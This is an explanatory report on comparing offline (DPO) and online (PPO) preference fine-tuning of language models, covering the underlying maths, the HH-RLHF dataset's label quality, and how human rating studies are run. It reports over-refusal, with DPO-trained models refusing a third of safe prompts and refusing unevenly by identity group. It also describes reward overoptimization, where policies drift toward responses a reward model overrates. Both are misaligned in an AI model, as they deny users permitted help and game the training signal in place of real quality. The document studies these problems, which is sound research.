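# Human ratings of helpfulness, harmlessness and diversity in evaluating offline reinforcement-learning fine-tuning of language models

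## What are offline and online fine-tuning, and why are people asked to judge the results?

A language model first learns to predict text by training on a very large amount of it. Developers then train it further (fine-tuning) to answer questions, follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. In much of this later training, people compare responses and mark the better one, and developers adjust the model to produce more responses of the preferred kind. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers can do it offline, on a fixed set of responses and labels collected earlier, or online, on responses that the model generates and a scorer rates during training. Offline training is simpler and cheaper. Researchers have tested whether it also produces an equally good assistant, using human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness and measures of how varied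 the responses are.

### The language model as a policy

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, a policy is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each situation. A language model fits that description. The situation is a prompt $x$ and the action is a whole response $y$. The probability of the response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), each of which depends on the prompt and on the tokens before it. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, write this as

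$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. For a response of ordinary length the product is tiny, so researchers work with its logarithm, a negative number such as −40.

Training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good responses that people wrote. OpenAI used about 13,000 prompts in this stage for its InstructGPT models, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A frozen copy of the resulting model then normally serves as the reference model, which is used to measure how far the model drifts during later training.

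Having experts write responses is expensive, and people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better. A preference pair records one such judgement as a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The InstructGPT labellers ranked four to nine responses per prompt, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs.

To turn pairs into something a model can learn from, most researchers assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. It supposes that every response has a hidden score $r$, and that the probability of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

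$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of three points gives 95%. Only the differences between scores matter, since adding ten to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The assumption is strong because it puts everything that matters about a response on a single scale. If one rater cares most about caution and another about usefulness, the model treats their disagreement as noise.

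A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers train it to assign high probability to the recorded choices by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the stored pairs.

### One objective for both families

Given a reward, the natural goal would be a policy whose responses score as high as possible. In practice developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference model:

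$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's responses. The second contains the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over those responses, of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)$. A response that is twice as likely under the policy as under the reference model contributes $\log 2$, or about 0.69. The constant $\beta$ sets how heavily the objective penalizes this divergence.

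Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it preserves the diversity of the output by preventing the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers. The penalty's effect in a given run depends on the constant $\beta$. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set it to 0.001 and typically saw divergences below 100. Their penalty was therefore typically less than 0.1 points, on a scale where a one-point difference means a 73% preference, and they suspected that they could have dropped it.

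### PPO: generate, score, update

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard online method in these comparisons, works towards the objective by trial and error. One cycle runs as follows.

1. The current policy generates a response to each prompt in a batch. The prompts need no human labels; InstructGPT used about 31,000 of them.
2. The reward model scores each finished response, and the training program subtracts the drift penalty, token by token in InstructGPT's case.
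3. A further network, the value function, estimates how much reward to expect. The update raises the probability of tokens that led to more reward than expected and lowers the probability of those that led to less. PPO limits how far a single batch can move the policy by clipping the ratio between each token's new probability and its old one.

The cycle then repeats with the updated policy. The method needs a reward model, a value function and a reference model alongside the policy, and these take memory and careful tuning.

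### DPO: the same objective as a loss on stored pairs

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) starts from a known fact about the objective: its best possible policy has an exact formula,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

The best policy, in other words, takes the reference model's probabilities and tilts them towards high reward. The quantity $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Nobody can compute it in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues turned the formula round to express the reward in terms of the policy:

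$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the troublesome $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss that anyone can compute from stored pairs, without a separate reward model and without generating any text:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

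This example calculates the loss for one invented pair of responses. The reference model gives the preferred response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −38. $\beta$ is 0.1, the value Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) chose for DPO in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*. The brackets contain the change from the reference model.

| | Preferred response | Rejected response | β × difference in changes | Loss |
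|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training | −40 (0) | −38 (0) | 0 | 0.693 |
| Policy A | −38 (+2) | −41 (−3) | 0.5 | 0.474 |
| Policy B | −45 (−5) | −48 (−10) | 0.5 | 0.474 |

At the start, the policy equals the reference model, so the implied probability of the recorded choice is 50% and the loss is $-\log 0.5$. Policy A has made the preferred response about seven times as likely and the rejected one about one-twentieth as likely, which raises the implied probability to 62% and lowers the loss. The pair also has less influence on the next update, because DPO weights each pair by how wrong the policy still is about it, and this pair's weight has dropped from 0.50 to 0.38.

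Policy B has the same loss, even though it has made the *preferred* response about 150 times less likely. The loss depends on the gap between the two changes, and that gap is the same. Lambert, in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, lists a fall in both probabilities among DPO's core problems. The lost probability goes to responses outside the pair.

Some offline methods train on single responses, each with a reward, rather than on pairs. For example, A-LoL (Advantage-Leftover Lunch RL) keeps only the responses that score higher than the reference model's expected score. A plain preference pair records which response won but not by how much, so the choice of format affects what information is kept.

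### Two distinctions that are easy to merge

The words "online" and "offline" cover two separate questions. One is when the feedback arrives: during training, from some scorer that can mark new responses, or beforehand, as fixed labels. The other is where the responses come from. Training is on-policy if the current policy generated them, and off-policy if another model did, or an earlier version of the same one. Guo and colleagues define the two separately in an appendix, and the usual methods fall out like this:

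| Method | Source of the responses | Arrival of the feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | Another model, or the reference model before training: off-policy | Before training: offline |
| Iterative DPO | The policy as it stood at the start of the round: on-policy at first, then increasingly off-policy | Between rounds: online, in instalments |
| Online DPO | The current policy: on-policy | At every step: online |
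| PPO | The current policy, or one a few updates old: on-policy or nearly so | At every step: online |

Offline DPO becomes off-policy even when the stored responses came from the reference model. These responses match the policy at the first step, but less closely as training changes the policy. Training can also use fresh feedback on old responses, though Guo and colleagues call this rare.

Iterative DPO is hard to classify. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) describes its three stages. Developers first train a preference model on the stored pairs. The current policy then generates several responses to each prompt, and the preference model picks the best and the worst. Finally, developers train the policy on those new pairs with the ordinary DPO loss, and the last two stages repeat. Guo and colleagues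 count the method as both online and on-policy, although their appendix classifies responses from previous versions of a policy as off-policy.

The difference between offline and online fine-tuning is better treated as a matter of degree. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) measure it by $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model. Online DPO has $s = 1$ and offline DPO has an infinite $s$. They also trained "semi-online" versions with $s$ set to 5, 10 and 100. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, likewise places online preference optimisation midway between its offline form and full on-policy reinforcement learning.

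In PPO, as in DPO, people usually make their judgements before training begins. PPO uses a reward model trained on those judgements to score new responses during the run. Bai and colleagues came closer to the everyday sense of "online". For about five weeks, they showed new policies to crowdworkers, collected new comparisons and retrained roughly weekly. They called this "online" training but warned that their usage was unconventional, because they trained a new model each time instead of continuing to train the old one.

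These distinctions matter because comparing DPO with PPO changes the loss, the source of the responses and the form of the reward all at once. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) avoided this by giving the online and offline methods the same loss and the same initial preference data, so that only the source of the responses differed. Moving from offline to iterative DPO also makes more than one change, since it adds a separate preference model as well as fresh responses. In September 2026 Zhang and colleagues argued that this model accounts for part of the advantage that others had credited to fresh responses. They tested policies with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters and used a reward model, not human raters, to judge the results.

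### Why the training numbers cannot pick the winner

An offline DPO run produces a loss and a PPO run produces an average reward. These are in different units, so they can't be compared directly. More importantly, each measures how well the policy fits the signal used to train it, so neither is a reliable measure of success.

Lanchantin and colleagues note that DPO has no theoretical guarantee that expected reward rises as its loss falls. Xu and colleagues give an example in which a reference model splits its probability evenly between two responses and gives a third none. The dataset holds one pair, in which the first response beats the second. DPO's loss reaches its minimum once the second response has zero probability, so a policy that gives the first response 10% and the third 90% counts as perfect, even though nobody compared the third response with either of the others. PPO rules that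 policy out because it penalizes drift from the reference model. Real models never assign a probability of exactly zero, so the example shows that the failure is possible but not how often it happens.

Loss is also an unreliable guide to the quality of a trained model's responses. Tang and colleagues found that offline policies were better than online ones at telling the preferred response in a pair from the rejected one, but worse at generating responses. They judged the responses with a preference model that they treated as the truth, not with a panel of people. In InstructGPT's supervised stage, validation loss got worse after the first pass through the data, but further passes improved the human ratings.

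Reward models also make mistakes, and training a policy for high reward pushes it towards responses they overrate. Bai and colleagues measured this effect by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate preference model on each half. They then trained policies against one model and checked them with the other. The two models' scores agreed until about 150,000 training samples, after which the model used for training gave higher scores. They acknowledge that this check can understate the problem, because two models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. When crowdworkers compared snapshots of the policy directly, their preferences also differed from the preference model's predictions.

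Tang and colleagues found on each of four datasets that judged quality rose and then fell as a policy moved away from its starting point, in both online and offline training. The effect may be stronger online, where the policy keeps training on its own changing output and on the reward model's errors in scoring it. *CroCo* (2026), a study of preference tuning across languages, attributes online DPO's worse performance than offline DPO in one of its experiments to this feedback loop. If so, using the training reward to judge the results would favour online methods in the very cases where the reward model's errors had made their output worse.

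So the comparison needs a judge that took no part in training. In one artificial task, Rafailov and colleagues defined the true reward themselves, using a classifier that detects positive film reviews, and plotted that reward against drift. Summaries and dialogue have no such known reward, so the researchers used the win rate, which is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's response to its opponent's. They used GPT-4 as the judge, then asked people to check its judgments of the summaries. To keep evaluation separate from training, Guo and colleagues used one language model for training feedback and a different one for evaluation, and they added human raters.

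People are asked to judge the results because the reward that fine-tuning optimizes is only an estimate of what people prefer. Their ratings may not be an independent check, though, if the same labellers also supplied the training preferences, because the policy may have learned those labellers' particular tastes. The InstructGPT team therefore also hired a second group of labellers who had produced none of the training data.

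### What "helpful" and "harmless" ask of a rater

The terms "helpful" and "harmless" come from Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), who proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant clearly tries to do the task or answer the question, as concisely as it can. It asks for details when it needs them, and ideally it redirects a badly conceived request. A harmless assistant is not offensive or discriminatory, even by implication. It politely refuses to help with a dangerous act, and it gives sensitive or consequential advice with modesty and care. Askell and colleagues warned that all the criteria are at least somewhat subjective, and that what counts as harm varies between people and cultures.

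Raters usually receive only loose definitions of helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues, who produced the public HH-RLHF dataset, mostly let crowdworkers apply their own sense of the terms. For helpfulness, workers chose the "more helpful and honest" of two responses, so honesty was not rated separately. The instructions asked whether a response was a thoughtful and reasonable attempt to help in the way a friend or expert would. For harmlessness, workers tried to provoke bad behaviour and then picked the *more harmful* response. "Harmless" in that data therefore means only that a response was judged less harmful than the alternative.

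The InstructGPT labellers at first judged whether an output was potentially harmful, but the team dropped this question because it required too much guessing about how someone might use the text. The team replaced it with narrower yes-or-no questions, such as whether the output contains violent content or denigrates a protected class. When helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness conflicted, the team had labellers put helpfulness to the user first during training, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. A response that the training labels favoured could therefore be rated lower in the evaluation.

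## Where do the conversations come from, and how reliable are their labels?

Many comparisons of fine-tuning methods rely on one public dataset, HH-RLHF, which Anthropic released in 2022. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited it in *Beyond the Safety Bundle* and counted more than 1,000 citations and more than 200 models trained on the data. A single experiment may use the dataset's preference pairs to train both the offline policy and the reward model that scores the online policy, then use its held-out prompts and responses as the test. A faulty label can therefore introduce errors into both methods and distort the comparison between them.

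### How Anthropic collected the conversations

Crowdworkers chatted with a language model through a web page. At each of the model's turns, they saw two responses, picked one, and continued the conversation from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. In the helpfulness task, workers asked for advice or for help with any text-based job. In the harmlessness task, known as red-teaming, they picked the more harmful response, so the other one is labeled "chosen" in the public files.

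Each conversation continued from the response the worker picked, so helpfulness conversations tended to improve as they went on and red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. A model tested on a late turn of a red-teaming conversation has to reply to a history in which the assistant has already behaved badly. Bai and colleagues later regretted this design and advised others to have workers continue from the better response.

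The data came in three tranches, which differ mainly in the models that wrote the responses:

| Tranche | Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A 52-billion-parameter model trained to act as if prompted with examples of good assistant behaviour | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same model, with a preference model picking the best of several samples, usually 16 | 52,000 | 2,000 |
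| Online | A succession of RLHF-trained models, updated roughly weekly | 22,000 | None |

Nearly all the harmlessness comparisons involve the earliest and weakest model. A policy trained offline on them therefore learns to be harmless mostly from choices between two of that model's responses.

Most of the workers were Americans on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. Early on, roughly 20 people had supplied about 80% of the data. The team reviewed those workers and kept the ones whose conversations were varied and sophisticated, assuming that people who wrote well would also judge well. It did not select workers by the accuracy of their choices. The interface recorded how strongly workers preferred the response they chose. The team dropped comparisons with the weakest level of preference and gave the rest equal weight, with no ties.

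### What 63% agreement does to a test

Anthropic's researchers later labelled about 320 of the test pairs and agreed with the crowdworkers on about 63% of them, compared with the 50% expected by chance. InstructGPT's training labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The margin of error for a sample of 320 is about five points either way, and Bai and colleagues suspected that this sample was unrepresentative, because their preference models also did several points worse on it than on the full test set. But 63% is still low, given that pairs with weak preferences had already been removed.

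It allows a rough estimate of how often the "chosen" response is really the better one. Suppose that every pair has a right answer and that the two groups make mistakes independently. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers' labels are right 63% of the time. If both groups were equally accurate, with probability $p$ of being right, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

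$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.63, \qquad p \approx 0.75.$$

One common test counts how often a reward model or policy prefers the "chosen" response. If a model's true accuracy is $a$, its measured accuracy $m$ against labels of accuracy $p$ satisfies

$$m - \tfrac{1}{2} = (2p-1)\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

A perfect model would score only 63% or 75%, depending on which assumption holds. In the first case, a true gap of ten points between two models would shrink to about three points, and a tester would need about fifteen times as many pairs to detect it equally reliably. In the second, the gap would shrink to about five points, and the tester would need about four times as many pairs.

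Random labeling mistakes harm training less, because a model averages over many labels. Anthropic's largest preference model learned from the crowdworkers' labels, yet it agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

Averaging labels does not remove mistakes that follow a pattern, and a test built on those labels rewards any model that makes the same mistakes. Bai and colleagues did not expect workers to check facts, and noticed that the workers often preferred responses with broken web links. *Wait, that's not an option* (2024) reports that three annotators checked 50 examples from a filtered part of HH-RLHF and found that more than 40% of the "chosen" answers were incorrect. With a sample this small, the true share in that part of the data could be anywhere from about a quarter to a half. A model that gives correct answers could lose marks on pairs where the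 chosen answer is wrong.

Label errors also affect win-rate tests, in which raters make fresh judgements but often compare a model's response with the stored "chosen" one. Baheti, Lu and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Leftover Lunch*, the paper that introduced A-LoL, and first had GPT-4 compare the "bad" test responses with the "good" ones. GPT-4 preferred the "bad" response in 25% of 83 safety comparisons and 30% of 240 helpfulness comparisons. These figures exclude pairs for which GPT-4's preference changed when the responses were swapped. Those pairs are likely to be the close calls, so the disagreement over all pairs may well be higher.

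A-LoL's filter removed about 46,000 of 143,000 "good" responses. The A-LoL team read the 50 with the lowest advantage (reward minus expected reward) and found that 26 were unsafe because they contained offensive statements or malicious advice. Two more expressed inappropriate opinions, and the team did not consider the other 22 high quality either. An automatic classifier marked 118 of the lowest 1,000 as offensive.

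These responses come from the extreme end of the dataset, so they are weak evidence of its average quality. They still matter for interpreting A-LoL's results, because a method that discards bad examples has an advantage on data with many of them, and that advantage could shrink on cleaner data. Before training, the team had already removed about 20,000 examples whose responses broke off at a colon, such as "Here are some options:".

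### What people found when they reread the pairs

Chehbouni and colleagues concentrated on the harmlessness data. They read 400 conversations to work out a set of categories, then sorted a random 10% of the 42,000 "chosen" harmless conversations, about 4,200 in all:

- **Acceptable (11.8%).** The assistant declined for safety reasons, or explained why the subject was harmful.
- **Unhelpful (44.5%).** The response was harmless only because the model had failed. It produced nonsense, repeated the question or did not understand it.
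- **Harmful (43.7%).** The assistant went along with the request or expressed harmful opinions, and the worker had preferred it because the alternative was worse.

In one "chosen" response from the last group, the assistant offers to help a user pay a worker off the books and then suggests buying a slave.

The auditors sorted the conversations themselves, with only one auditor reading each. When they sorted 400 conversations a second time, agreement between the two passes was moderate (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The totals barely changed, with 162 harmful conversations in one pass and 170 in the other. The overall proportions are therefore more reliable than the category of any single conversation.

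Most of this comes from workers having to choose between two bad responses, not from labelling error. A worker who prefers gibberish to a racist answer has followed the instructions correctly. But because the "chosen" response can also be harmful, a new model that beats it on safety may only have beaten a harmful response.

Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, had people relabel part of HH-RLHF to find out what makes labels unreliable. Some labels were plain mistakes. In one conversation, a user who liked the idea of board games for a date asked for other activities. The "chosen" response talked about board games again, while the rejected one suggested dancing, hiking and cooking. Where the new annotators disagreed with each other, the main causes were different thresholds for the same fault (37%), different criteria (29%) and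 questions that were matters of taste (28%). Where they agreed that both responses were bad, the main reasons were that both made harmful suggestions (39%) or both contained false or irrelevant content (36%). The original workers had no "both are bad" button, so they had to choose one response anyway.

These faults can affect models trained on the data. Chehbouni and colleagues used DPO to train three older models, chosen because they had not had extensive safety training, and counted refusals on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. GPT-2 Large refused about 0.1% of both kinds after training on the helpfulness data alone. After training on the full dataset, it refused 61% of the unsafe prompts but also 34% of the safe ones. The other two models, with 2.7 and 2.8 billion parameters, showed the same pattern.

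Refusal rates also varied with the group mentioned. GPT-2 Large refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" appear more often in the harmlessness data than in the helpfulness data, and the auditors suspected that models had learned to associate these words with harm. They tested this by removing every example whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms. Refusals of safe prompts fell from 34% to 23% for GPT-2 Large and from 26% to 21% for OPT, but rose slightly for Pythia.

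The auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry". The trained models also produced more apologies for not understanding the question, so some of the counted refusals were probably these apologies, a kind of failure that workers had rewarded in the original data.

### Estimates from automatic relabelling

Rereading the whole dataset by hand would be expensive, so several teams have used models to search for wrong labels. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different order, and averaged the gap between their scores for the chosen and rejected responses. For about 25% of the training pairs, the rejected response had the higher average score, even though the models had been trained to score the chosen one higher.

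A reward model can also reject a label that reflects an unusual but reasonable taste, so this is not an independent check. Wang and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 label the validation pairs. It agreed with the original label on 96% of the 500 pairs with the largest positive gap, but on only 16% of the 500 with the most negative gap. Where the gap was near zero, agreement was 54%, little better than chance. In one such pair, the user asks for help with a running routine. One response asks what kind of running the user is interested in and the other asks what kind of program the user wants, so no rater could reliably pick the better one.

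Such pairs may be common. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) reports that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair are much more alike than those in UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by a language model. When the researchers flipped labels at random, reward models trained on HH-RLHF also lost confidence sooner than those trained on most of the other datasets, which suggests that HH-RLHF's original labels were noisier.

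The highest estimate comes from Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. They used Cleanlab, a program that looks for probable label errors, and it flagged 39% of HH-RLHF. Their count of 321,600 samples is exactly twice the number of training pairs, which indicates that they judged each response separately. A bad response that a worker correctly preferred to a worse one then looks like a label error. The audit's findings suggest that such cases are very common in the harmlessness data, so 39% is a poor estimate of how many pairs have the wrong winner.

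Researchers also disagree about what to do with doubtful labels. *Elephant in the Room* (2024) describes a cleaned version of the dataset, made by having GPT-4 sort every pair into six types and discarding those it found toxic, vague, repetitive or empty. *RLTHF* (2025) instead flipped the 25% of labels that conflicted with a reward model, reported that DPO did better on the flipped data, and used the flipped labels as the ground truth in all its experiments. Those results therefore measure agreement with a reward model, and only indirectly agreement with people.

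In a broader test, *Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) applied 13 cleaning methods to four datasets and used DPO to train Llama3-8B on each result. Removing every pair whose label disagreed with the scores of a majority of six public reward models gave the highest average reward on all four datasets. On HH-RLHF, this raised the reward from 6.0 to 7.3. Flipping the same labels instead raised it to 7.0, but on PKU-SafeRLHF flipping cut the reward from 6.3 to 3.2, so it is not a safe general repair. The rewards came from another reward model, which may favour data cleaned by reward models, and human raters did not check them.

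### Datasets that separate helpfulness from safety

An HH-RLHF pair records only which response won on a single quality. For BeaverTails, a 2023 dataset that builds on Anthropic's red-teaming data, annotators first checked each question-answer pair against 14 categories of harm, including violence, discrimination and privacy, and marked it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. They then ranked the responses to each prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. An evaluator can therefore see when the winning response is still unsafe, which took a manual audit to establish for HH-RLHF.

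Chehbouni and colleagues report that annotators considered 45% of the preferred options harmful. The auditors also ran their own classifier on the conversations marked harmless, and it classified 19% of them as unhelpful. That figure is approximate, because the classifier was right about 79% of the time on unhelpful responses in HH-RLHF.

PKU-SafeRLHF likewise labels helpfulness and safety separately, and combines labels from people and a language model. Pan and colleagues' program flagged only 1.4% of the dataset. The difference from HH-RLHF is probably partly due to the form of the labels, because PKU-SafeRLHF has a safety label for each response, which suits a program that examines one response at a time. Machine assistance can also make labels more consistent without making them more correct.

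Newer datasets differ in who rates the responses and in what preferences those responses let raters express. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) compared seven datasets after filtering out questions with objectively correct answers. They automatically identified the features that distinguish the responses in each pair, then estimated how each feature changed a response's chance of being preferred, holding length constant.

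In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered a response's chance of winning by 14 points. On LMArena, a website where visitors compare models, refusing a request lowered it by 31 points. A policy that complies more often could therefore look worse to HH-RLHF raters and better to LMArena voters. These correlations do not prove that the refusals caused the votes, but they are a reason not to pool the two datasets as if their labels meant the same thing.

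Ratings depend as much on the responses being rated as on the raters. PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instruction, to start conversations guided by their values. PRISM drew responses from 21 models, which often differed in tone or in whether they answered at all. Community Alignment had one model write four responses reflecting different values, so style varied little and content varied more. Community Alignment is therefore better than PRISM for studying what people want advice to contain, but less informative about refusals.

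| Dataset | Size and labellers | What the label records | Known faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (2022) | About 169,000 pairs; mostly US crowdworkers | The more helpful, or the less harmful, of two responses | About 63% agreement with researchers; few acceptable "chosen" responses in the harmlessness data |
| BeaverTails (2023) | More than 300,000 question-answer pairs; human annotators | Safety in 14 categories, plus separate rankings for helpfulness and harmlessness | Many preferred responses are still harmful |
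| PRISM (2024) | 1,500 people from 75 countries | Preferences among responses from 21 models | Differences in style and refusal can obscure differences in content |
| PKU-SafeRLHF (2025) | 118,251 samples in Pan and colleagues' count; people and a language model | Helpfulness and safety, separately | Mixes human and machine judgement |
| Community Alignment (2025) | Annotators in values-guided conversations | Preferences among four responses, some with written reasons | Little variation in style, so little evidence about refusals |
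| LMArena (ongoing) | Visitors to a public website | Preference between two models' responses | Voters penalize refusals, often in favour of toxic content |

Careful labelling may not make every label reliable, because some raters have no stable opinion to record. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) removed highly inconsistent annotators from two human-feedback datasets, which changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Removing random answers should mostly have strengthened the existing majorities, but the researchers found that the inconsistency leaned in a particular direction, so adding more raters of the same kind would not cancel it out.

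### Do prompts from 2022 still separate current models?

Yeh and Li's 2025 benchmark still uses HH-RLHF, though the models being tested have improved enormously. The prompts did distinguish between the small models of 2023. GPT-4 compared responses from Baheti and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter models with the dataset's "chosen" responses. The models' win rates ranged from 24% for the reference model to 55% for the best A-LoL variant on helpfulness, and from 36% to 73% on safety.

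Indirect evidence suggests that the stored responses are now easy for current models to beat. If two modern models beat them 97% and 98% of the time, with 400 comparisons for each model, the one-point difference would be about the size of the sampling error, and the test could not rank the two models.

Comparing the two models directly avoids that ceiling, but the prompts still have to be hard enough to produce different responses. Many of the helpfulness conversations are about cooking, history and holidays. Some red-teaming prompts are harmless, such as a question about what to write with alphabet soup, and others are requests that most current assistants would refuse, such as one for a senator's home address. If both responses are acceptable, raters have to choose based on smaller differences. Bai and colleagues found a similar problem in 2022, when their preference models were less accurate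 on pairs in which both responses scored highly. Formatting could then decide the result. On LMArena, headings, lists and bold type are associated with a 19-point higher chance of winning, after controlling for length.

The harder red-teaming conversations may have remained more useful, especially those in which the assistant has already begun to misbehave. But the prompts have been public since 2022, and newer models may have trained on them. A direct test would have the same raters compare the same current models on the old prompts and on newly written ones, to see how often each set produces a clear winner. Without that test, a tie between two strong models on HH-RLHF is weak evidence that their training methods are equally good, because the prompts may have been too easy.

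## How is a rating study run, and how are votes turned into a result?

Two models can tie because the prompts were too easy or because the researchers collected too few votes to detect a real difference. Published studies rarely rule out the second explanation. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 that used human ratings of long generated texts, and found none whose researchers had calculated in advance how many ratings they needed.

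### Preparing the comparison

Researchers can generalize from a random sample of prompts to the set it came from. They can also draw a fixed number from each part of the set, which is called stratified sampling. Baheti and colleagues did this for their 200-item rating study, taking equal numbers from four parts of HH-RLHF. Only one part contains red-teaming conversations, so about 50 items tested safety. Picking prompts by hand is riskier because researchers may unintentionally favour ones that suit their own method.

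Researchers then choose the decoding settings, which control how a model turns its probabilities into text. One setting, top-p sampling, discards the least likely tokens at each step. Bai and colleagues stopped using it because people preferred their RLHF models' responses without it. The gaps between their models were also smaller than in an earlier experiment. They thought dropping top-p was the main difference between the two experiments, although the crowdworkers had changed too. If two methods use different settings, their ratings reflect the settings as well as the training.

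Before the vote, researchers should also choose one checkpoint (saved version) of each model, using separate validation data. If they rate several checkpoints and report the best, they favour whichever method had more checkpoints rated. Each checkpoint comes from only one training run, and repeating the training with a different random seed produces a different model. Collecting more votes on the first model doesn't measure that variation.

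Raters should not know which method wrote which response, and the order of the responses should be random for each item so that a habit of choosing the left-hand one doesn't favour one method. Votes cast out of habit still pull the win rate towards 50%, which makes real differences harder to see.

Raters need instructions that settle hard cases, such as whether a refusal counts as helpful and what to do when both responses are unsafe. Practice items show whether raters have understood the instructions. Mei and colleagues trained their own coders for three weeks. Each coder worked through ten papers alone, discussed differences with the lead researchers, who clarified ambiguous definitions, and then coded five more papers as a test. Few rating studies of language models describe training this thorough.

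### Four ways to ask for a judgement

| Format | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Choice between two responses | Which one raters prefer, even if they could not put a number on the difference | Whether the winner is any good, or how much better it is |
| Score from 1 to 5 | Whether a response reaches an acceptable standard | Differences between responses with the same score; raters may also use the scale differently |
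| Best of several responses | The favourite among many methods, with few votes | The order of the losing responses |
| Live conversation | How models behave over several turns, on requests that raters invent | How the models compare on a fixed set of prompts |

When a rater compares two responses, a "tie" can mean that both were good or that both were bad. *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of text-to-speech systems in Indian languages, gave raters separate "both good" and "both bad" buttons. This distinction matters for harmlessness because two safe responses and two dangerous ones would otherwise get the same vote. Raters in that study also had to submit an overall choice before they saw six detailed questions, and they could not change it afterwards.

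Scoring two responses often gives a different result from choosing between them. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, asked people to score a 7-billion-parameter model's responses from 1 to 7 and, separately, to choose between them. The two formats gave different results in 58% of 500 comparisons. Some of these differences were not reversals but cases where the scores tied and raters still chose a winner. About 80% of the scores were above the midpoint, which made ties more likely.

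The format also affected which method appeared better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's choices and another on its scores, and used each to select the best of several responses. When people judged the results by choosing, the system trained on choices led the original model by 11.2 points and the one trained on scores by 5.3. When people gave scores instead, the leads were 4 and 5 points respectively. If fine-tuned policies behave the same way, a test based on choices could favour DPO, which trains on choices, over methods that train on numerical ratings.

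When raters pick the best of several responses, similar responses split the vote. Suppose 40% of raters prefer method A and 60% prefer the style that B and C share. If that 60% divides evenly between B and C, A wins with 40% to their 30% each, even though it would lose a direct comparison with either. Having raters rank all the responses avoids this but takes longer.

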